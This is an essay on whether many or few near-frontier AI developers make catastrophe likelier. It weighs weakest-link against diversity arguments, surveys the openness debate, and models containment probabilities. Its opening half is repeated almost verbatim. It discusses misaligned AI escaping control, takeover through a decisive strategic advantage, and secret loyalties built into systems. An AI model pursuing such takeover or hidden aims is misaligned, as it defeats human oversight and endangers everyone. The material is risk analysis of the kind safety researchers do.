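# Does having many developers near the AI frontier raise or lower the risk of catastrophe?

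## What are the two arguments, and how crowded is the frontier?

A small number of companies in the United States and China train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write text and software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Several of these companies now have systems of similar capability. A near-frontier developer is an organisation whose best AI system is within months of the most capable one. People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether the world is safer with many such developers or few.

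The weakest-link argument is that with many developers near the frontier, catastrophe depends on the least careful one. The diversity argument is that many comparable systems under separate control keep any single failure or actor from being decisive. Governments considering merging AI projects, limiting their number or holding all of them to one standard have to judge which argument is closer to the truth.

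### The premises

The weakest-link argument runs as follows.

1. Several developers under separate control each have a system capable enough that its failure or misuse could start a catastrophe.
2. These developers differ in how careful they are, and nobody can hold the least careful to the standard of the rest.
3. Once one system starts to cause catastrophic harm, the other developers and their systems cannot stop it in time. (The argument depends most on this premise.)
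4. Therefore the least careful developer largely sets the risk for everyone, and an additional developer can raise that risk but cannot lower it.

The diversity argument starts from nearly the same facts.

1. Several developers under separate control have systems of comparable strength, so none has a decisive lead over the others.
2. The systems fail separately: when one goes wrong or falls into the wrong hands, most of the others still work as intended.
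3. The working systems, and the people who run them, are able to contain the one that failed, and they choose to do so. (The argument depends most on this premise.)
4. Therefore no single failure or actor decides the outcome, and more developers of comparable strength mean less risk.

The two sides disagree mainly about containment, which means stopping one system's failure or misuse before it becomes a catastrophe. If containment is hopeless, having few developers is safer, because each additional one raises the chance that at least one fails. The effect of adding developers is harder to judge if containment usually works, because each new one could cause a failure or help defend against one.

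A person can easily hold both arguments at once. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*, a post on the programming blog Pointers Gone Wild, tells a weakest-link story in which nine laboratories build safe systems and a tenth does not. The nine successes could make matters worse for a while, since people would conclude that someone had solved the safety problem. Yet the post's remedy is that "the only defense against AI is more AI", which is the containment premise of the diversity argument.

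The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein state the diversity argument most clearly. In their example, each new superintelligent system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humanity may still have some influence as a member of a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second world. They concede that humanity could be a civilian casualty of a long war among AI systems, and that if such wars are likely enough, it may be safer to have one system win.

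The example depends on two assumptions. One is again containment, because a friendly tenth helps only if the hostile nine tenths cannot overrun it. The other is that the systems' values are independent of one another, because only then does the law of large numbers make it likely that about a tenth will be friendly. If every developer trains its systems in much the same way, nearly all of them may turn out friendly or nearly all hostile, and a hundred systems are then hardly safer than one.

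### How the dispute began

OpenAI's founders made the case for many AI systems when they launched it as a non-profit in December 2015. Their announcement, OpenAI (2015), called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the passage a day later with the words "as is possible safely", but OpenAI's own page lacks that qualification. Part of the motive was rivalry with Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

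The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs whether open AI might empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together hold the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands. His answer contains almost all of the diversity argument, and it bases the containment premise on an analogy to human society.

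Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander quoted that exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He thought Altman was worried about the wrong person. He describes a race between Dr. Good, who will test his system for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is faster. If Dr. Good also publishes his methods, Dr. Amoral can simply download them and turn the system on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

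Alexander's conclusion was conditional, though later retellings tend to omit the conditions. He feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from feeble to superhuman ability within weeks, combined with systems that are difficult to control. He allowed that if AI instead improved slowly and stayed easy to correct, the world would probably end up with many roughly equal systems, and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. In 2026, several rival companies have comparable systems, which looks more like slow improvement than a hard takeoff. This is much weaker evidence that AI will stay easy to correct, and a slow start does not rule out a later jump.

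Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had petitioned for transparent AI, gave Alexander a different answer. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, expected the first human-level AI to require large-scale computing resources, so Dr. Amoral would need the machines as well as the plans. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly shared Alexander's worry. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison has reproduced, Sutskever granted that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system in a hard takeoff, and wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open".

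The first long academic treatment was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). Bostrom reasoned that if methods were open, competitors would differ only in computing power and data, so more of them would reach the frontier together. The leader would then have less time for safety work. If a control mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is ready, a developer with a year's lead can finish it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place. A safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times slower creates the same problem. With a large enough pool of competitors, Bostrom expected at least one team to proceed without adequate safeguards.

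Bostrom also considered the hope that other AIs would "hem in" one that escaped control, but found it "quite problematic". Many AIs need not act on behalf of humans, just as the existence of many competing modern humans did little for the other hominid species. AIs built from the same template may share a flaw, and open development makes a common template more likely. Even if a balance of power held at first, it might not last. Bostrom did see a real benefit in a crowded field, because a small group would find it harder to capture the future. But judging by the overall effect on existential risk, he tentatively opposed closer competition.

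His paper did not settle the matter among people who shared his concerns. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people disagreed both within the AI safety community and outside it, and that many feared letting a few people control the most powerful AI and choose its values.

### Three dangers

Bostrom divided the subject into a control problem (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) and a political problem (getting the people with AI power to use it for the common good). The political problem is easier to handle in two parts. That makes three dangers, and the number of developers affects each differently.

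Both arguments apply fully to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A hurried developer is more likely to release a misaligned system, and well-behaved systems of similar strength are the most likely means of stopping it. The developers that matter here are mostly those near the frontier, because a misaligned system that is far behind will face stronger systems.

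Misuse means using an AI system to cause serious harm on purpose. The weakest-link argument is strongest here because of the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to cause a harm compared with preventing it, given similar resources. Bostrom's example is a microbe that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. If many independent actors can make it, somebody eventually will, and Altman's well-meaning majority is little help because their restraint doesn't undo the harm from the one person who releases it. Altman's argument is much more plausible where defence is easier than attack. Misuse also increases the number of actors who matter, because a system only has to be capable enough to cause the harm. A developer a year behind the leader may still matter, and so does everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can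 download, run and alter.

Power concentration means a small group gaining lasting control that others cannot check. The weakest-link argument applies least to this danger, because a group that wants to take over has to get well ahead, and every comparable rival makes that harder. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares one Western project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) with several. Forethought's researchers worried that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose malpractice, make it easier for insiders to give the system a secret loyalty to one person, and sit closer to the US government. Their best guess was that centralisation is "probably net bad" for these reasons. They held this view loosely, but told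 readers not to be very confident of the opposite.

Forethought's reasoning about misalignment depends heavily on its starting assumptions. It expected a merger to remove some racing between Western companies but provoke China into moving faster, and it judged that regulation could temper much of the Western racing anyway. Someone who doubts that such regulation will arrive could accept the whole argument about power and still favour the merger to reduce the risk of misalignment. A person can consistently want fewer developers for fear of misuse and more for fear of a coup, but these aims conflict, so they have to decide which danger is larger.

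### Who is near the frontier at the end of 2026

The most convenient common measure is the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking company that runs it, published a new version on 27 October with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 58. As is now usual, the lead was short. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Opus, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then overtook Carbon. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives the November scores for the three American leaders. The Chinese scores below are from October.

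| Developer | Country | Best scored model | Index score | Points behind the leader | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 | closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 | closed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 8 | closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 | not yet released on 27 October |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 | open |
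| Zhipu AI | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 | open |

No European company is close to the frontier. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the ranking, and Google held the sixth with a score of 50. Any ranked model from a European company, Meta or Musk's xAI therefore scored at most 50. Any ranked European model with openly released weights scored at most 32.

Results vary more from test to test than a total shows. Of the nine tests in the October edition, Anthropic's models led four, OpenAI's led two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's led one each. Moonshot beat every American company on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But scores were far apart on the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 per cent, and the best model with released weights 13 per cent.

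Other rankings place the Chinese developers closer. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 73.62 in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and DeepSeek's model 58.95. The gap is very small on Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists scores for the last week of November of 1527 for Google's best model, 1512 for Meta's, 1507 for Anthropic's and 1488 for Moonshot's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that voters would choose Google's answer over Moonshot's about 56 per cent of the time. I would not read much into these scores as a measure of capability, and neither should a regulator, because the same list puts Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, a point above Fable 5.2.

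## What are the two arguments, and how crowded is the frontier?

A few companies in the United States and China train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write text and software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Several of these companies now have similarly capable systems. A near-frontier developer is an organisation whose best system is within months of the most capable one. People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether the world is safer with many such developers or few.

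The weakest-link argument is that when many developers are near the frontier, catastrophe depends on the least careful one. The diversity argument is that having many comparable systems under separate control keeps any single failure or actor from being decisive. Governments considering whether to merge AI projects, limit their number or hold all of them to one standard have to judge which argument is closer to the truth.

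### The premises

The weakest-link argument runs as follows.

1. Several developers under separate control each have a system capable enough that its failure or misuse could start a catastrophe.
2. These developers differ in how careful they are, and nobody can hold the least careful to the standard of the rest.
3. Once one system starts to cause catastrophic harm, the other developers and their systems cannot stop it in time. (The argument depends most on this premise.)
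4. Therefore the least careful developer largely sets the risk for everyone, and an additional developer can raise that risk but cannot lower it.

The diversity argument starts from nearly the same facts.

1. Several developers under separate control have systems of comparable strength, so none has a decisive lead over the others.
2. The systems fail separately: when one goes wrong or falls into the wrong hands, most of the others still work as intended.
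3. The working systems, and the people who run them, are able to contain the one that failed, and they choose to do so. (The argument depends most on this premise.)
4. Therefore no single failure or actor decides the outcome, and more developers of comparable strength mean less risk.

The main disagreement is about containment, which means stopping one system's failure or misuse before it becomes a catastrophe. If containment is hopeless, fewer developers are safer, because the chance that at least one fails rises with their number. The effect of adding developers is harder to judge if containment usually works, because each one might cause a failure but might also help contain another's.

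It is easy to hold both arguments at once. *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems*, a post on the programming blog Pointers Gone Wild, imagines that nine laboratories build safe systems and a tenth does not. The nine successes could make matters worse for a while, because people would conclude that the safety problem was solved. This is a weakest-link argument, but the post's remedy, that "the only defense against AI is more AI", is the containment premise of the diversity argument.

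The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the clearest version of the diversity argument. Suppose that each new superintelligent system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humanity may still have some influence as a member of a coalition, as small states do. They tentatively prefer the world with many systems. But they concede that humanity could become a civilian casualty of a long war among AI systems, and that if such wars are likely enough, it may be safer for one system to win.

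The example assumes that the hostile nine tenths of systems cannot overrun the friendly tenth, which is again an assumption about containment. It also assumes that the systems' values are independent draws, because otherwise the law of large numbers does not ensure that about a tenth will be friendly. If every developer trains its systems in much the same way, nearly all of them may turn out friendly or nearly all hostile, and a hundred systems are then hardly safer than one.

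### How the dispute began

OpenAI's founders argued for many AI systems when they launched the organisation as a non-profit in December 2015. In their announcement, they wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quotes the passage with the wording "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" is missing from the passage on OpenAI's own page. Part of the motive was rivalry with Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

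The journalist Steven Levy asked the two co-chairs whether open AI would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together hold the bad ones in check, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went off the rails or fell into Dr. Evil's hands. His answer contains nearly all of the diversity argument, and it bases the containment premise on an analogy to human society.

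Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander quoted that exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought Altman was worried about the wrong villain. Alexander imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test his system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is faster. If Dr. Good also publishes his methods, Dr. Amoral only has to download them and turn the system on, so the most careless person in the world determines how fast everyone moves.

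Alexander's conclusion rested on his fear of a "hard takeoff", a jump from feeble to superhuman ability within weeks or so, combined with systems that are difficult to control. He allowed that if AI instead improved slowly and stayed easy to correct, the world would probably end up with many roughly equal systems, and OpenAI's approach would then make the most sense. The field of 2026, with several comparable systems from rival companies, looks more like his slow case. But that is little reason to think AI will be easy to control, and a slow start does not rule out a jump later.

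Bill Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was an early answer to Alexander. Hibbard, who had petitioned for transparent AI, pointed to the large amount of computing that the first human-level system would need. Dr. Amoral would therefore need the machines as well as the plans. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, shared some of Alexander's worry. In an email reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Sutskever granted that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system in a hard takeoff. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open".

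In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if AI methods were open, competitors would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would reach the frontier together. A close race would make it harder for the leader to be careful. If a control mechanism takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is ready, a developer with a one-year lead can finish it and still be first, but one with a one-month lead may be overtaken. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times slower. With enough competitors, Bostrom expected at least one to proceed without adequate safeguards.

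Bostrom also considered the hope that other AIs would constrain one that escaped control, but called it "quite problematic as an argument for openness". The other AIs might not act on humans' behalf, just as competition among modern humans did little for other hominid species. AIs built from the same template may also share a flaw, and open development makes a common template more likely. An initial balance of power might not last, either. He did see a benefit in a crowded field, since it would make it harder for a small group to take control of the future. Weighing these points by their effect on existential risk, he tentatively opposed closer competition.

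People who shared his concerns still disagreed on the question. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that opinion was divided both inside and outside the AI safety community, and that many people feared concentrating the power to build such AI and choose its values.

### Three dangers

Bostrom divided the subject into a control problem (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) and a political problem (getting the people who gain power from AI to use it for the common good). The political problem is easier to handle in two parts, so there are three dangers, and the number of developers affects each differently.

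Both arguments apply fully to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A hurried developer is more likely to release a misaligned system, and well-behaved systems of similar strength are the most likely to stop it. The developers that matter here are mostly those near the frontier, because a misaligned system that is far behind will face stronger systems.

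Misuse is people using an AI system to cause serious harm on purpose. The weakest-link argument is strongest here when the offence-defence balance (how hard it is to cause a harm compared with preventing it, given similar resources) favours the attacker. Bostrom's example is a microbe that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to guard against. If many independent actors can make it, somebody eventually will, and Altman's well-meaning majority is little help, because one person can release a pathogen even if a thousand others decline to. Altman's picture is much more plausible where defence is easier than attack.

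Misuse also changes who should be counted. A system only has to be good enough for the crime, so a developer a year behind the leader may still matter. Everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) matters too.

Power concentration means a small group gaining lasting control that others cannot check. The weakest-link argument applies least to this danger, because a group that wants to take over has to get well ahead, and every comparable rival makes that harder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work) with several. Forethought worried that with a single project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose malpractice, insiders could more easily build a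 secret loyalty into the system, and the project would be closer to the US government. For these reasons, its best guess was that centralisation is "probably net bad". The paper presents this conclusion as tentative, but argues that readers should not be very confident of the opposite.

On misalignment, Forethought expected a merger to reduce racing between Western companies but push China to move faster, and judged that regulation could temper much of the Western racing anyway. Someone who doubts that such regulation will arrive could accept every step of Forethought's argument about power and still favour the merger because of misalignment. A person can consistently want fewer developers for fear of misuse and more for fear of a coup, but these aims conflict, so they have to decide which danger is larger.

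### Who is near the frontier at the end of 2026

The most convenient common measure is the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The benchmarking company that runs it, Artificial Analysis (2026), published a new version on 27 October with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 58. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then overtook it, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, overtook Carbon. *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the November scores for the three American leaders. The Chinese scores below are from October.

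| Developer | Country | Best scored model | Index score | Points behind the leader | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 0 | closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 | closed |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 8 | closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 | not yet released on 27 October |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 33 | open |
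| Zhipu AI | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 33 | open |

No European company is among the leaders. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in the ranking, and Google was sixth with a score of 50. Any European model in the ranking therefore scored at most 50, or at most 32 if its weights were publicly available. Meta's best model also scored at most 50.

Results vary a good deal from test to test, which a total doesn't show. Of the nine tests in the October edition, Anthropic's models led four and OpenAI's two. Google, Meta and Moonshot led one each, with Moonshot ahead of every American company on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. But on the research tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The best model with released weights scored 13 per cent.

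Other rankings place the Chinese developers closer. HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026) reports that SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation, gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 73.62 in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and DeepSeek's model 58.95. There is almost no gap on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Google's best model at 1527 in the last week of November, Meta's at 1512, Anthropic's at 1507 and Moonshot's at 1488. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would choose Google's answer over Moonshot's only about 56 per cent of the time. But votes are a poor guide to capability. The same list ranks Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model, one point above Fable 5.2.

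Alibaba is the hardest company to place. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, a day before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Both models came too late for the index scores above. On Arena's separate list for web-interface coding, Qwen4-Max ranks ninth at 1752, within the margin of error of GPT-6.2 Astra at 1761. Alibaba has kept its weights closed, so Chinese AI can no longer be equated with open weights. By a fair count, three developers are beyond dispute near the frontier (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), and three more (Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba) qualify only on some measures.

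How far open-weight models trail depends heavily on the tests. On the previous version of Artificial Analysis's index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On the new version, the closest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind, and Moonshot had not yet made its weights available to download. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind and scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. The new version relies more on private questions, which developers cannot train on, and more on scientific work. Either change could account for some of the difference between the two versions. Points also do not convert neatly into months, since the top score rose by 7 in the two weeks after 27 October.

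Public scores also leave out systems that the public cannot use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations. OpenAI likewise restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. The model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Restricted systems like these may matter more for misuse, and for defence against it, than anything on a leaderboard, and developers may have even stronger systems that they use only internally.

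Computing capacity is the other large omission. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting, for about $1 a task, and 58 at its highest, for about $10. That 23-point spread is wider than the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Two developers with equal scores can therefore be far from equal in practice if one can afford to run a hundred thousand copies at full effort and the other only a thousand.

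## When does one developer's failure decide the outcome for everyone?

Three developers are indisputably near the frontier, and a generous count gives six. Whether more developers means more danger depends on how their failures combine. Economists have long studied the similar problem of how people's individual efforts combine into a benefit they all share.

### Hirshleifer's three types of good

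A public good, such as a stable climate, is open to everyone, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two alternatives to this summation good. A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount the whole community gets. A best-shot good is as large as the largest contribution, or X = max xᵢ.

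Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to distinguish three cases. If a city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' total labour, the defence is a summation good. If attackers will climb over the lowest stretch, it is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, it is a best-shot good.

Varian, an economist, was mainly interested in computer systems, whose reliability depends on many programmers and administrators. In his model, each person benefits if the system works and bears a cost for each unit of effort. With a summation or best-shot good, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. With a weakest-link good, the person with the lowest ratio sets everyone's level of effort, because nobody gains by working harder than whoever works least.

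Varian finds that adding people makes a summation system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is likely to contain both a more willing contributor and a more reluctant one. If everyone is identical, though, adding people doesn't change the reliability of a weakest-link system. So if safety is strictly a weakest-link good, a tenth developer adds risk only if it might be less careful than all of the other nine.

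Weakest-link goods at least discourage free-riding, because a person who does less than everyone else reduces their own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who moved in turn. As the theory predicted, free-riding was least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Varian's model likewise predicts that people who can see one another's effort will settle on the highest level that the least motivated of them will support.

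This offers limited comfort about AI. A developer that fears a catastrophe has a selfish reason not to cause it, but the players in such experiments know what they stand to lose, while AI developers disagree about how large the danger is. The highest level that the least motivated developer will support may also still be too low.

Varian also finds that a negligence rule can produce the right amount of effort in a weakest-link system, whereas making whoever causes a failure pay for the damage does not in general. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a level of due care, and only those who fall below it pay. This helps partly because everyone then knows which level to match.

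Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find all three types of public good in AI safety. Shared standards for assessing AI are something like a summation good because they need contributions from many countries. Basic safeguards and monitoring are a weakest-link good because unsafe development in any one place can endanger everyone, as a new disease can. A breakthrough in making systems robust, or in proving mathematically that they behave as specified, is a best-shot good because everyone could adopt it once somebody had found it.

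This helps explain why both sides can sound right. Discovering how to build safe AI is a best-shot problem, so having more developers helps by adding attempts. But getting everyone to use the discovery is a weakest-link problem, and each additional developer is another that could fail to use it. Blomquist and colleagues also note that many safety techniques make systems more capable, so companies and governments may prefer to keep them secret, which would make it harder for a discovery to spread.

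In AI misuse, the attackers can be as strong as their best member while the defenders are as weak as their worst. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models this kind of contest. When all the attackers value success equally, only one of them makes an effort in the most stable equilibrium, and the others free-ride. The model fits misuse if attackers need only one poorly guarded AI system. It fits less well if defenders can still limit the damage after an attack has begun.

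### Three structures of risk

Hirshleifer's types describe effort, so we need to add probabilities to describe catastrophe. Let p be the chance that one developer's system fails dangerously during some period, and n the number of developers. Suppose for now that all developers have the same p and that their failures are independent. The total risk then depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe.

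**Any failure is enough to cause catastrophe.** This is the weakest-link argument with no containment. Each developer avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The risk of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with each added developer.

**All must fail.** If one working system can contain all the others, catastrophe requires every system to fail. If each of n developers' systems fails independently with probability p, the risk is p^n, which falls exponentially as developers are added. This is the diversity argument with perfect containment.

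One system may become capable enough to determine the outcome for everyone, good or bad, before any other does. In that case, if every developer has the same probability p of failing, the risk of catastrophe is p, however many developers there are.

The table sets p at 5 per cent only to illustrate how much the structure matters. Nobody has measured the true figure.

| What causes a catastrophe | Formula | One developer | Three developers | Six developers |
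|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 1 − (1 − p)^n | 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Failure of all | p^n | 5% | 0.0125% | 0.0000016% |
| Failure of the first decisive system | p | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With three developers, the risk of catastrophe is more than a thousand times higher if one failure is enough to cause it than if all three must fail. Two people who agree exactly on how careful each company is could therefore still disagree by that factor about the risk.

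Under the any-failure formula, a tenth developer adds risk even if it is as careful as the other nine, because it is one more developer that could fail. This differs slightly from a weakest-link good, where only the lowest contribution counts. The formula is closer to what Cornes (2007) calls a "weaker link" good, in which low contributions matter most but the others still count. Cornes treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link good as the extreme case. The weakest-link argument is a claim of the milder kind, so it gives two separate reasons to worry about a crowded frontier. More developers mean more chances of failure, and also a greater chance that one of them is reckless.

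### What happens if failures share a cause?

Developers might use the same training method, data or flawed safety test, so one mistake could affect all their systems. If a fifth of each system's 5 per cent chance of failure comes from such a shared cause, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the systems fail together, and each has a further 4 per cent chance of failing alone.

With three developers, correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure from 14.3 to 12.4 per cent, but raises the chance that all three fail from 0.0125 to about 1.0 per cent, an eightyfold increase. It therefore weakens the weakest-link argument a little and the diversity argument much more. If every failure has a shared cause, both figures are 5 per cent, so three developers pose the same risk as one.

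A shared cause of failure also limits how much containment can reduce the risk. With independent failures and perfect containment, going from one developer to three would reduce the risk by a factor of 400. If a fifth of the risk comes from a shared cause, the reduction is only about a factor of five, because when all the systems fail together, none is left to respond. Researchers would need to measure how strongly the failures of real systems are correlated.

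### How good would containment have to be?

In practice, containment would presumably work some of the time. If c is the chance that other developers, their systems or anyone else contain a given failure, each developer causes a catastrophe with probability p(1 − c), and the total risk from n developers is 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n.

If a sole developer has a 5 per cent chance of failing and nobody can contain the failure, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. Three developers, each with the same chance of failing, match that risk if each failure has about a 66 per cent chance of being contained. Six need about 83 per cent. When each developer's chance of failing is small, the required figure for n developers is close to 1 − 1/n, so it hardly depends on how likely each one is to fail. For three developers, it is about two in three whether that chance is 1 per cent or 5 per cent.

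This comparison favours the diversity argument in two ways. It assumes that nobody could contain a sole developer's failure, although governments and ordinary security teams might. If they contained half of such failures, three developers would be as safe as one only if about 83 per cent of their failures were contained. It also assumes that each developer is as careful in a crowded field as it would be alone. If competition doubled each one's risk to 10 per cent, three developers would again need about 83 per cent of failures to be contained.

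Containment may also work well against one failure but badly against several at once. Suppose that working systems can always contain a single failure but never two. A sole developer still carries a 5 per cent risk, because it has no rival to contain its failure. With two developers the risk falls to 0.25 per cent, but it then climbs to 0.7 per cent with three and 3.3 per cent with six, and passes 5 per cent with eight. A few developers are therefore much safer than one, while eight or more are riskier than one. This simple case shows that the safest number could lie between one and many, although the debate often treats "more" and "fewer" as the only options.

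### When one developer is much less careful

The weakest-link argument gets its name from the worry that one developer may be much more likely to fail than the others, which is lost if we assume equal risks. Suppose two developers each have a 2 per cent chance of failure and a careless third has a 20 per cent chance. If any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and the failures are independent, the total risk is 23.2 per cent, most of it from the third developer.

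| Change | Total risk if any failure is enough |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Remove one careful developer | 21.6% |
| Halve the risk of both careful developers | 21.6% |
| Halve the risk of the careless developer | 13.6% |
| Bring the careless developer down to 2% | 5.9% |
| Remove the careless developer | 4.0% |

Bringing the careless developer up to the standard of the others removes almost as much risk as shutting it down, while shutting down a careful one barely helps. A policy that reduces the number of developers without regard to which remain could therefore achieve very little, and a merger that put the careless developer in charge of everything would leave a risk of 20 per cent.

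The careless developer accounts for most of the total risk mainly because its own risk is so high. Cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.96 points, and the same cut at a careful developer lowers it by 0.78 points. It would still be worth removing a point of risk at each careful developer if that could be done easily, but they have little risk left to remove.

### When the first system decides

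The third structure applies only if one system would decide the outcome for everyone. The usual reason given is that its developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom, as quoted by Forethought, defined as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A developer might gain this advantage if its AI took over the work of improving AI, so that a lead of a few months grew very quickly.

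A commenter on Forethought's article concluded that if the gap between human and superhuman ability is small, or if an AI takeover is likely, the number of projects close to AGI hardly matters compared with the quality of the first one to get there.

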